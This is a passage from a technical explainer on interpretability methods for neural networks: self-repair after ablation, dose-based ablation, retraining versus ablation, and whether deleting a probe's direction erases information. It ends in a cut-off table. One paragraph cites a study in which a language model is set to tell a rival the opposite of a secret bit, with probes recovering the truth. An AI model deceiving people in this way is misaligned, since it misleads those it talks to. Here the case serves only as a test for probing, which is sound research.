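where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right word's raw score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

Self-repair occurred in many later layers across several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. When the same head was ablated, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the score rose. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablation.

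Some self-repair occurred even for heads with no later components that could respond. Its source was the final normalization, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$, before the model computes word scores. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

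Suppose the right word's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of those 15 points, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that $S/S'=1.02$. The score then changes by $0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21$. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, although no other component has compensated for its removal.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. The size of this offset also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the residual stream shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

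A second source was a small number of MLP neurons that oppose the ablated head. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a word's score and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds $-0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Zeroing the head also removes the neuron's contribution, so the score falls by only $0.3x$ even though the head's direct effect was $x$. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP offset 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons involved varied across prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest offsets on more than 16% of tokens.

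Rushing and Nanda also suggest why models might contain backups that no one designed. Under their *iterative inference* hypothesis, many layers reduce the error remaining in the stream's current estimate of the answer. The component $b=x-a$ in the toy network does this by supplying whatever part of $x$ is missing. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers began to copy names when the researchers fed them the stream from the point where the name movers normally read it. The hypothesis doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda note that heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to be backed up.

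### Ablation as a dose

A standard ablation gives only two measurements, one with the component intact and one without it. They cannot show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or responds in proportion to the signal all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) separated these possibilities by changing the signal in steps.

In one study, researchers asked four models whether statements were true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, the researchers found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the *core*, that carry more than half of the difference in the model's verdicts between true and false statements.

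Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement $x$ and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With the midpoint $m=\tfrac12(a(x)+a(x'))$ and the difference $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$, the team set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The dose $\lambda$ measures how much of the core's true-or-false signal is left:

- At $\lambda=+1$ the neuron has its normal value.
- At $\lambda=0$ it has the midpoint value, which does not distinguish the two statements.
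- At $\lambda=-1$ it has the value for the opposite statement.

Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose, $\lambda=2(m-v)/\Delta$. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, so replacing the activation with 4 gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives $-2$ on the true statement and $+2$ on the false one, so it pushes the network towards "false" in both cases and doubles the normal signal on the false statement. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the prompts include equally many true and false statements, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for individual pairs. With matched prompts, resample ablation gives a dose of roughly $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Ahmad and colleagues argue that some of the apparent noise in self-repair comes from such uncontrolled doses.

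At each dose, they measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, also computed in the dosed network, and recorded how much the margin in favour of the right verdict fell. A positive contribution $E$ supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. They found that, to a good approximation,

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda.$$

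The constant "own" is the contribution from information that reaches the direction by other routes. The slope $\gamma$ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the verdict through that direction. A direction with negative $\gamma$ works against the core and is called a *counterweight*, while one with positive $\gamma$ passes the core's signal on and is called a *relay*.

For one counterweight neuron in Qwen, own is $-1.78$ on true statements and $\gamma$ is $-1.16$. The line gives a contribution of $-2.94$ in the intact model ($\lambda=1$), $-1.78$ with the core's signal removed ($\lambda=0$) and $-0.62$ with the signal inverted ($\lambda=-1$). The neuron pushes against the correct verdict in all three cases, but less strongly each time. Removing the core's signal raises the neuron's contribution by 1.16, which would be recorded in an ablation study as self-repair.

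Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The team fitted each line to the doses $+1$, 0 and $-1$, then tested it at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model. The median error was 9% of a direction's range.

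These tests give stronger evidence that the response is gradual than that it is exactly linear. A curve through the same three doses predicted the new measurements more accurately than the line did, although adding curvature hardly changed the estimated slopes. Beyond $\lambda=-1$, the responses level off and the line no longer fits.

### Why a standing opposition looks like repair

The contributions of these directions change from the first step of weakening the signal. If they were backups that switch on after a failure, their contributions should stay flat at first and then jump at some threshold. A counterweight applies roughly the same negative multiplier to the core's signal before and after the intervention, so its opposing contribution shrinks when an ablation removes the signal, without any mechanism for detecting damage.

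A counterweight does not have to oppose the right answer in the intact network. The toy component $b=x-a$ follows the law exactly, with $E(\lambda)=2-2\lambda$. In the intact network, its $x$ and $a$ terms cancel, so it contributes zero and looks dormant. One Mistral neuron shows nearly the same pattern, with an own contribution of $0.095$ and a slope of $-0.093$. A component can therefore look like an unused backup while it is already opposing another component.

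The weights provide some evidence that the slopes reflect the network itself and not just the experiment. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core's output vector aligns with the weights through which the direction reads the stream. Directions with closer alignment tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, alignment doesn't predict a slope's sign. It also correlates with a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as with its slope, so it isn't specific evidence for the law.

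The team then applied the method to the IOI circuit, which other researchers had mapped. They varied two of the name movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 small and measured the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11, the only ones the change could reach. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Five of these are listed as backup name movers, which supports the view that the backups respond to ablation by easing an opposition that was already there. But the steepest slope, $-0.89$, belongs to head 7 of layer 10, already known for suppressing words that the model is about to predict. The slopes of the five backups add up to only $-0.31$.

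Of the other three heads, two hardly responded and one had a curved response. That last head receives much of the signal through head 7 of layer 10, and its response became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 7.

This account is based mainly on one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their output weights favour or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the network as a whole. They also do not rule out that components elsewhere switch on only after an ablation.

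### Normalization, release and other responses

Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure for normalization isn't directly comparable with the 4.5% that Ahmad and colleagues calculated. The 30% is a share of an ablated head's direct effect, averaged over tokens. The 4.5% is the most that normalization explains of the change in a counterweight's contribution, among three selected neurons in three models.

The interventions also differ. Deleting a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so normalization amplifies everything that remains. Replacing a core activation with its opposite may not shrink the stream. With large doses on true statements, the stream grew in Gemma and Qwen, so normalization weakened the remaining contributions. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound does not apply to deletion, so it does not overturn the earlier result.

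Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the shares under deletion. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in the IOI task and split the result into

$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

Here $H$ is the fall in the score difference between the two names, and $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads. $R$ is the reduction in opposition from heads that suppress the predicted name, $B$ is the response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalization. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced a total repair of 0.97, with 0.32 from $R$, 0.51 from $B$ and about 0.14 from $N$.

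The suppressing heads fit the standing-opposition account well. They lowered the score difference by 0.41 in the intact model, and most of that opposition disappeared after the ablation. The larger share, $B$, is harder to explain. In the Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected backup heads. The backups did not increase their contribution as they had after a full ablation. They seem to respond to wider changes in the network, not simply to the missing signal in their own input. A fixed response could still act through intermediate components, but direct opposition to the retrieval heads doesn't explain the increase.

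Gupta and colleagues also tested whether these responses protect the output. They ablated the retrieval heads while holding the responding heads at their values from the intact model. The table shows four of the six Pythia models they tested. A negative fall means the preference for the right name became stronger.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in output | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
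|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the backup heads' responses offset the whole loss, so ablation alone would make the retrieval heads look useless. In the largest, they offset only about a third. Holding the backup heads fixed made the damage worse in every model. In the 2.8B model, the drop with these heads fixed was larger than the contribution removed, so they also affected the output through later computation. The results with these heads fixed can therefore show whether the responses matter, but not exactly how much each head repairs.

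### Removing one component to find another

Since a backup can look irrelevant in the intact network, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, first remove the components that it might replace. For a candidate $u$ and a chosen set of primary components $\mathcal S$, their score is

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal S)=\mathcal E(\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal S})-\mathcal E(\delta z_u).$$

The vector $\delta z_u$ is the change in the model's word scores when only $u$ is ablated, and $\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal S}$ is the further change from ablating $u$ when $\mathcal S$ is already ablated. The function $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to words to which the model assigns higher probability. The score is high for a component that matters more once $\mathcal S$ is ablated, and zero for one that matters equally either way.

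In the self-repairing toy network, ablating $b$ alone has no effect, but ablating it after ablating $a$ changes the output from $x$ to 0, so the score identifies $b$ as a backup. The score does not detect the second copy in the redundant network, because ablating that copy reduces $y$ by $x$ whether $a$ is intact (from $2x$ to $x$) or ablated (from $x$ to 0), which makes its score zero.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small. In their setup, this lowered the score difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then ranked the other 141 heads with each method and used AUROC (0.5 is chance) to measure how well each ranking separated the eight documented backups from the rest.

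| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best estimate from the intact model (a gradient method) | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head only after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Comparing each head's effect before and after the removal matters because a head with a large effect afterward may have been important all along. The result also depends on which heads are removed. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths lowered the AUROC to about 0.40. With the original three removed, fixing the normalization at its intact value raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling did not expose the backups.

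The eight highest-scoring heads also partly compensated for the removal of the name movers. Holding these heads at their intact values after the removal lowered the score difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, though results for random heads varied widely. Adding the eight heads to a circuit without backups brought its response to losing the name movers closer to the full model's, roughly halving the gap from 0.47 to 0.24.

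Evidence from other tasks is weaker. The score agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit worked better than adding random ones every time. It worked better than adding the next-strongest heads of the same type, a harder comparison, in five of the eight.

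The method requires a researcher to identify the primary components first. If self-repair also masks the effect of removing them, ablating one component at a time may not reveal which they are. Measuring direct effects can help because it excludes the responses of later components, but it misses components that affect the output only through others.

### Is self-repair an artefact of abnormal activations?

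The studies differ in how far their interventions depart from ordinary activations.

| Study | Replacement | Is the value itself natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over prompts with unrelated names | Not necessarily |
| McGrath and colleagues | Value from another prompt in the dataset | Yes |
| Rushing and Nanda | Mainly a value from unrelated text | Yes |
| Ahmad and colleagues, $\lambda$ from $-1$ to $+1$ | Value on or between two matched prompts | Yes at the ends; within the range in between |
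| Gong and colleagues | Mainly zero | Not necessarily |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mainly zero | Not necessarily |

None of the interventions preserves the combinations of activations that occur naturally. Even at $\lambda=-1$, the core's activation indicates a false statement while other components still process a true one. Standard ablations often push the dose outside the range from $-1$ to $+1$. In the IOI experiment, mean ablation did this for 8% of prompt pairs with one of the two name movers and 40% with the other.

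Rushing and Nanda warn that many instances of self-repair may be uninteresting side effects of the abnormal states that ablation creates. Normalization is the clearest example, because it rescales the residual stream the same way regardless of what made it shrink. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed.

Abnormal activations are unlikely to explain all of the repair. The suppressing heads in GPT-2 XL lower the correct name's score even in ordinary runs, and the compensating components respond even to small interventions. Repair also occurs without deletion. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately crude settings, those heads lost 1.70 of their direct contribution, but the output fell by only 0.54.

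When self-repair happens because another component stops counteracting the ablated one, ablation correctly measures how much worse the network does without the ablated component, but understates what that component itself contributes. For example, if a head adds 1 and a component that depends on it subtracts 0.7, removing the head lowers the total by only 0.3. If the compensating response instead appears only under ablation, it shows what the network can do after a failure, not how it normally produces its answers. Experiments have not yet settled which description fits the self-repair that comes from backup heads.

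## Would retraining the network without the component give a better answer?

Distribution shift and self-repair both arise because ablation changes a network that has already been through training with the component in place. A researcher can instead leave component $A$ out from the start, train the reduced network from random weights on the same data, and compare the two:

$$\Delta_A^{\text{retrain}} = L(\text{network trained without } A) - L(\text{network trained with } A).$$

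The layers of the new network have learned to work without $A$, so the test doesn't expose them to unfamiliar activations. Results differ a little between training runs by chance, so researchers usually average them over several runs.

### Training again on images with missing pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued for retraining in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, though they removed input pixels rather than internal components. They wanted to compare attribution methods, which score each pixel by how much it matters to a classifier's decision. The usual test was to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy fell, but accuracy could also fall because the classifier had been trained only on whole photographs. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), blanks the pixels in the training images as well and trains new classifiers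 on those images. The better the attribution method, the lower the new classifiers' accuracy should be.

Retraining made a large difference. ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of photographs with a random 90% of their pixels blanked. Networks trained on photographs blanked in the same way reached 63.5%.

Without retraining, three standard attribution methods seemed to find important pixels. But when the team removed the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest and then retrained the network, accuracy was between 66.8% and 70.4%, higher than when they removed pixels at random. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates were far better at finding important pixels, and removing the pixels chosen by their best versions cut accuracy to about 11%.

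*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) later found a problem with the retrained scores. An attribution method blanks different pixels in each image, and the shape of the blanked region can reveal the image's class. A classifier that saw only these shapes reached almost 80% accuracy on a set of small photographs, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images. This problem doesn't arise when a researcher removes the same component for every input.

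Rong and colleagues then filled each gap with a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels, which is much harder to spot than a constant colour. The correlation between the rankings of eight attribution methods with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. They conclude that a good enough replacement makes retraining unnecessary, at least for ranking these methods.

A retrained score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the original network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring the attribution maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. On photographs of birds, blanking a random half of the pixels left accuracy at 71%, while blanking one random rectangle of the same area left it at 28%. The rectangle removes more information about the bird, but neither choice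 depends on which pixels the original network used.

Statisticians have had a similar debate about shuffling one variable's values across a dataset, which is resample ablation applied to an input. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) states in its full title that measuring a variable's importance "Requires at least One More Model". In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues agree that unrestricted shuffling is flawed, but propose restricted alternatives to reduce the problem.

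### A second path through the normalization layers

*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) has the clearest comparison of ablation and retraining for internal components. Tian studied sequence labelers, networks that assign a label to every position in a sequence. In the main task, the network labels each site on a chromosome by which of two ancestral populations it comes from.

The network is a stack of nine blocks of convolutions, which compute each output from a small window of positions. The first block covers 9 positions, and because later blocks space the positions in their windows further apart, all nine together cover 2,049. Engineers call this span the receptive field and usually assume that the network can't use anything outside it.

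Normalization layers can break that assumption. Such a layer rescales each activation $x_t$ using the mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$ of a set $S$ of activations:

$$z_t=\gamma\,\frac{x_t-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}+\beta.$$

If $S$ covers all 4,096 positions, every output depends on every position, however narrow the convolutions are. Each distant position has an effect of only order $1/|S|$, but together these effects are large. Adding the same constant to all the activations leaves $z_t$ unchanged, so the combined effect of the other positions exactly offsets the effect of $x_t$.

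The mean is very informative when labels come in long runs, because it indicates which label dominates the sequence. On a synthetic task where labels rarely switch, Tian calculated that a model can reach about 55% accuracy with 9 positions of context and 97.6% with the whole sequence. A one-block network with normalization along the sequence reached 96.7%.

### Ablation and retraining differ about tenfold

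Tian then measured the contribution of the eight blocks that enlarge the receptive field. Each block adds its output to a running sum, so deleting it is the same as zero ablation of that output. For comparison, Tian also trained the one-block network from scratch. The table shows the drop in accuracy on simulated chromosomes after each removal, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The five versions of the network differ only in their normalization.

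| Normalization | Pools along the sequence at test time? | Cost by ablation | Cost by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Per position | No | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Batch | No, only in training | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Instance | Yes | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Group | Yes | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Tian's explanation is that every block contains normalization layers as well as convolutions. Ablating the blocks therefore also removes part of the path that carries the summary of the sequence, so the measured effect includes both losses. A network trained with one block learns to get the summary from its remaining normalization layers. Without such a path, the two measurements differ only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, which Tian attributes to adaptation and to compensation by the remaining parts.

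With group normalization, the average drop over five levels of difficulty was 35.1 points after ablation and 4.2 after retraining. On real human chromosomes, the drops were 29.2 and 1.8, a ratio of 16, but the retraining figure varied so much between runs that the ratio is imprecise.

Ablation also gave a different trend across tasks than retraining did. When Tian ablated only the six blocks with the widest spacing, the share of above-chance accuracy that remained fell from 79% on the easiest task to 28% on the hardest. With retraining, it fell only from 97% to 90%. From ablation alone, one would conclude that harder tasks depend much more on long-range convolutions.

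The table is strong evidence that a one-block network can learn to use the normalization path, because the damage measured by ablation is similar in all five rows and almost all of the variation is in the damage measured by retraining. It doesn't show how much of the damage to the nine-block network came from cutting that path, from losing the convolutions, or from unfamiliar activations in the remaining layers. A more direct test would be to fix the trained network's normalization statistics at their averages and leave the convolutions unchanged. Tian recommends training once more with per-position normalization to see whether the conclusion changes.

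The confound also has a limited range. With about 0.3 label switches per sequence, a larger receptive field helped 8.3 times as much without the normalization path as with it, but with ten switches it helped only 1.3 times as much. Tian checked the code of 13 published sequence labelers and found that two normalize along the sequence at test time. Transformer language models usually normalize each token separately, so this path doesn't affect the ablations of GPT-2 and similar models.

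### A retrained network is a different network

The main objection to retraining is that it shows whether the architecture can do without a component, not how the trained network uses it. In the "is"/"are" network, retraining without $h_1$ would move its weight to the idle copy $h_2$, and the loss would return to 0.02 even though the original network relied entirely on $h_1$. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the importance scores.

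Even networks trained in the same way can develop different internal representations. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) reports that these representations were very similar across independent retraining runs of ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, but much less similar across runs of ResNet-56.

A small example shows how the two methods can give opposite answers that are both right. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\eta$ be noise that is $+3$ or $-3$ independently of $y$. A network receives three numbers,

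$$x_1=y+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad x_3=y+2\eta,$$

and has learned to compute $x_1-x_2=y$. Replacing $x_2$ with its mean, 0, leaves $y+\eta$, which always has the sign of the noise, so accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. A network retrained without $x_2$ can compute $2x_1-x_3=y$ and get every answer right. The trained network needs $x_2$, but the task does not. A linear probe on $x_2$ alone would be at chance, because $x_2$ contains no information about the label.

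Hooker and colleagues' artificial test works in much the same way. In their data, 4 of 16 features carry information about the label, and all 16 share a source of noise. Removing the other 12 quickly damaged a fitted linear model but had no effect after refitting. The first result is correct about the fitted model, because a least-squares model uses those 12 features to subtract the shared noise. Hooker and colleagues treat that result as a mistake because the 12 features carry no information about the label.

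Something similar happens in language models. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch without rewarding it for predicting words that it could copy from an earlier repetition. Only one of its 128 attention heads strongly matched repeated text, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. Yet the model was almost as good at inferring a task, such as naming a country's capital, from a few examples. Its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model.

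A model can therefore learn such tasks with much less copying, but the ordinary model still used copying for some of its answers. When the examples no longer included the right answer, the ordinary model's accuracy was 15.1%, compared with 22.1% for the model that copied less.

Massive activations are another case. Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2 depends on these few huge, nearly constant values, which act as a bias. But a GPT-2 trained with explicit bias terms in its attention layers never develops them, because those terms supply the same bias.

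Retraining can also make a component look more important than it is in the finished network, because some components mainly help with learning. Positional embeddings, which give attention heads information about the order of tokens, are an example. A transformer can infer token order without them, since each token can attend only to earlier ones, but *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that it learns to do so slowly. In the paper's experiment, a model trained for 16,000 steps without the embeddings did worse than one trained with them. A third model, trained with the embeddings for 14,000 steps and then without them for 2,000, matched the model that kept them throughout.

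Retraining is the right test for someone designing the next network, or asking whether the remaining inputs contain enough information for the task. Someone who wants to explain, monitor or edit an existing network needs an ablation, preferably with a replacement that adds little false information, such as the optimal constant. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since testing all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small separately would require at least 156 training runs.

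### What a short fine-tuning can show

A compromise that takes less compute than full retraining is to remove the component from the trained network and continue training briefly. If performance recovers, the remaining parts can take over the component's role after a little training. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports such a recovery in a 120-billion-parameter language model. When its developers dropped the main positional encoding late in training, the loss rose by about 0.12 and then quickly came back down.

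A network that recovers after retraining may still have been using the component before its removal. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained a small language model to recognise names in text, then zeroed the half of its neurons most associated with place names. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score had recovered to 0.915, and neurons in earlier layers were doing much of what the zeroed neurons had done. Many of those in earlier layers had originally responded to related concepts.

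Retraining does not always reorganise a network this much. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) found that, in a pruned model of atoms and molecules, the importance rankings of the surviving channels before and after retraining correlated at 0.81.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) distinguish how sensitive a network is to disturbances of its weights from how well retraining can make up for their removal. Some disturbances of the largest 10% of a classifier's weights cut accuracy by 45–80%. When they removed these weights and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level. Almost all of this lasting loss came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and the network recovered almost fully when other groups of large weights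 were removed.

A network may fail to recover only because the component was removed too abruptly. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the varying scale factor in GPT-2's normalization layers with a constant. Doing this to all layers at once broke the model irreparably, but doing it one layer at a time, with fine-tuning in between, worked. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) reports similar losses after simultaneously fading out every normalization layer except the last.

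Fine-tuning also needs a control, because the extra training can improve the model by itself. Baroni and colleagues' results for GPT-2 small on text like that used for fine-tuning were:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.101 |
| Fine-tuned without normalization | 3.080 |
| Fine-tuned for as long with normalization | 3.013 |

The network without normalization performs 0.067 worse than the control, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Removing normalization seems to help slightly if the comparison is with the original network instead.

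Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling." They show that a GPT-2 model can learn to perform almost as well without normalization, but the original model may still use it. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty that pushed the scale of the residual stream towards the same value at every token, which makes a constant factor a better substitute for normalization. They also found that GPT-2's "confidence neurons", which other researchers think adjust the model's certainty through normalization, are inactive in the fine-tuned models.

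## Does deleting the direction a probe found delete the information?

To find out whether an existing network uses a property, researchers often combine a probe with an ablation. They train a linear probe, treat its weights $w$ as a direction in activation space, and remove the activation's component along that direction. With $\hat w=w/\lVert w\rVert$, a vector of length 1, the altered activation is

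$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

The later layers then compute from $h'$, and the researchers measure how much the network's accuracy on its task falls. They usually take a large fall as evidence that the network needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it does not.

Both inferences assume that $h'$ no longer contains the property. The original probe can't test this because $\hat w\cdot h'=0$ for every input, so the probe gives every input the same score, whatever else $h'$ contains.

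### The refit test

In a *refit test*, a researcher trains a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the ablation deleted a direction but left the information in place.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example, similar to the "is"/"are" network with its idle copy. The activation is $h=(y,y)$ for a two-valued property $y$, and the probe happens to use only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction gives $h'=(0,y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second.

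But a probe trained to favour small weights would use both copies equally, and deleting its direction would leave $(0,0)$. So exact copies alone don't make the deletion fail with an ordinary probe. The covariance example below shows how noise makes it fail.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, 2022) had already explained misleading results from a related method by suggesting that a model can hold two copies of the same information. They edited activations in BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, until a probe read a different grammatical structure from them, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If the probe has learned one copy of the structure and the later layers use the other, the edit changes only the probe's copy, so the answer stays the same and the model seems not to use grammar.

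They also found this redundancy in BERT. At layer 4, one half of the 768 activations carried an estimated 2.2 nats (a unit of information) about a word's depth in its sentence's grammatical tree, and the other half carried 2.6. Together the halves carried only 2.7 nats, so most of the information was in both.

Their remedy is the *dropout probe*, which has a random part of its input blanked at every training step so that it can't rely on a single copy of the information. Earlier work had found no sign that a BERT model trained to answer questions used grammatical structure, but edits made with dropout probes shifted its answers to ambiguous prompts such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?" In two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit changed a probability by more than 1%. But those models gave the same answer to every prompt in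 the test, so they may have been hard to shift with any edit.

Ablating $\hat w$ can still be informative when a probe refit after the deletion recovers the property. Like a retrained network, the new probe can switch to another copy of the property, but the later layers of the original network cannot. If deleting $\hat w$ does far more damage than deleting other directions with the same variance, the later layers respond to something along $\hat w$. If accuracy does not fall, a successful refit makes the result harder to interpret, because the network may be using another copy.

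Refitting can also mislead in the other direction, by making information look missing when it is still there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a language model should tell an ally the true value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. One probe was refitted for a particular version of the prompt, using only ally conversations. It was perfect on new ally conversations but had an AUROC of 0.08 on rival ones, where 0.5 is chance. A probe fitted once on another version of the prompt was also perfect on ally conversations and reached 0.986 on the same rival ones, so the information was still readable. A refit test should train and test the new probe on the same mix of inputs.

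### Reading a property and removing it take different directions

Suppose a property has two equally common classes whose average activations differ by the vector $\delta$. Within each class, the activations follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The best linear probe then has weights

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

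and its accuracy is $\Phi\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to numbers with little noise. The probe's direction is therefore the best one for measuring the property, while $\delta$ is the direction in which the average activation moves when the property changes.

For example, two uncorrelated numbers with $\delta=(1,\,0.1)$ and variances 1 and 0.01 are equally informative, because the class averages are one standard deviation apart in both. But the probe's weights are $(1,10)$, which point almost entirely along the second number. The probe's accuracy is $\Phi(0.707)$, or 76%.

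Deleting the direction $(1,10)$ leaves the direction $(10,-1)$. Along this direction, the class averages still differ by 0.985 and the standard deviation is 0.995, so a refitted probe has an accuracy of $\Phi(0.495)$, or 69%. Deleting $\delta$ instead makes the class averages equal, and a refitted probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

Deleting the difference between class averages is called *mean projection*. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed it to remove a property in a single step. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation, which is why mean projection works.

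The proof has two parts:

- *Equal averages are enough.* A linear probe's average score over a class is its score at the class average. For any convex loss, which includes the usual ones, scores that spread around their average can only raise the expected loss. The probe therefore does no better than if each activation were replaced by its class average. If those averages are all the same, this amounts to a constant guess.
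- *Equal averages are necessary.* If the averages differ, start from the best constant guess and give the probe a small weight in the direction of the difference. This lowers the usual logarithmic loss, so some linear probe beats the constant.

A linear map therefore erases a property exactly when it sends the differences between class averages to zero. For $K$ classes, these differences span at most $K-1$ dimensions. Deleting one direction is thus enough to erase a two-valued property, as long as that direction is $\delta$, the difference between the two class averages.

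Many maps meet this condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes, its formula reduces to

$$r(h)=h-\frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average activation. LEACE measures the property along the probe's direction $w$ but subtracts along $\delta$. It also preserves the overall average, whereas the usual deletion sets the component along $\hat w$ to zero. The difference resembles that between mean and zero ablation.

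For the two-number example, with $\mu=0$, the results are:

| Change to the activation | Accuracy of a refitted probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0 |
| Delete the probe's direction | 69% | 0.03 |
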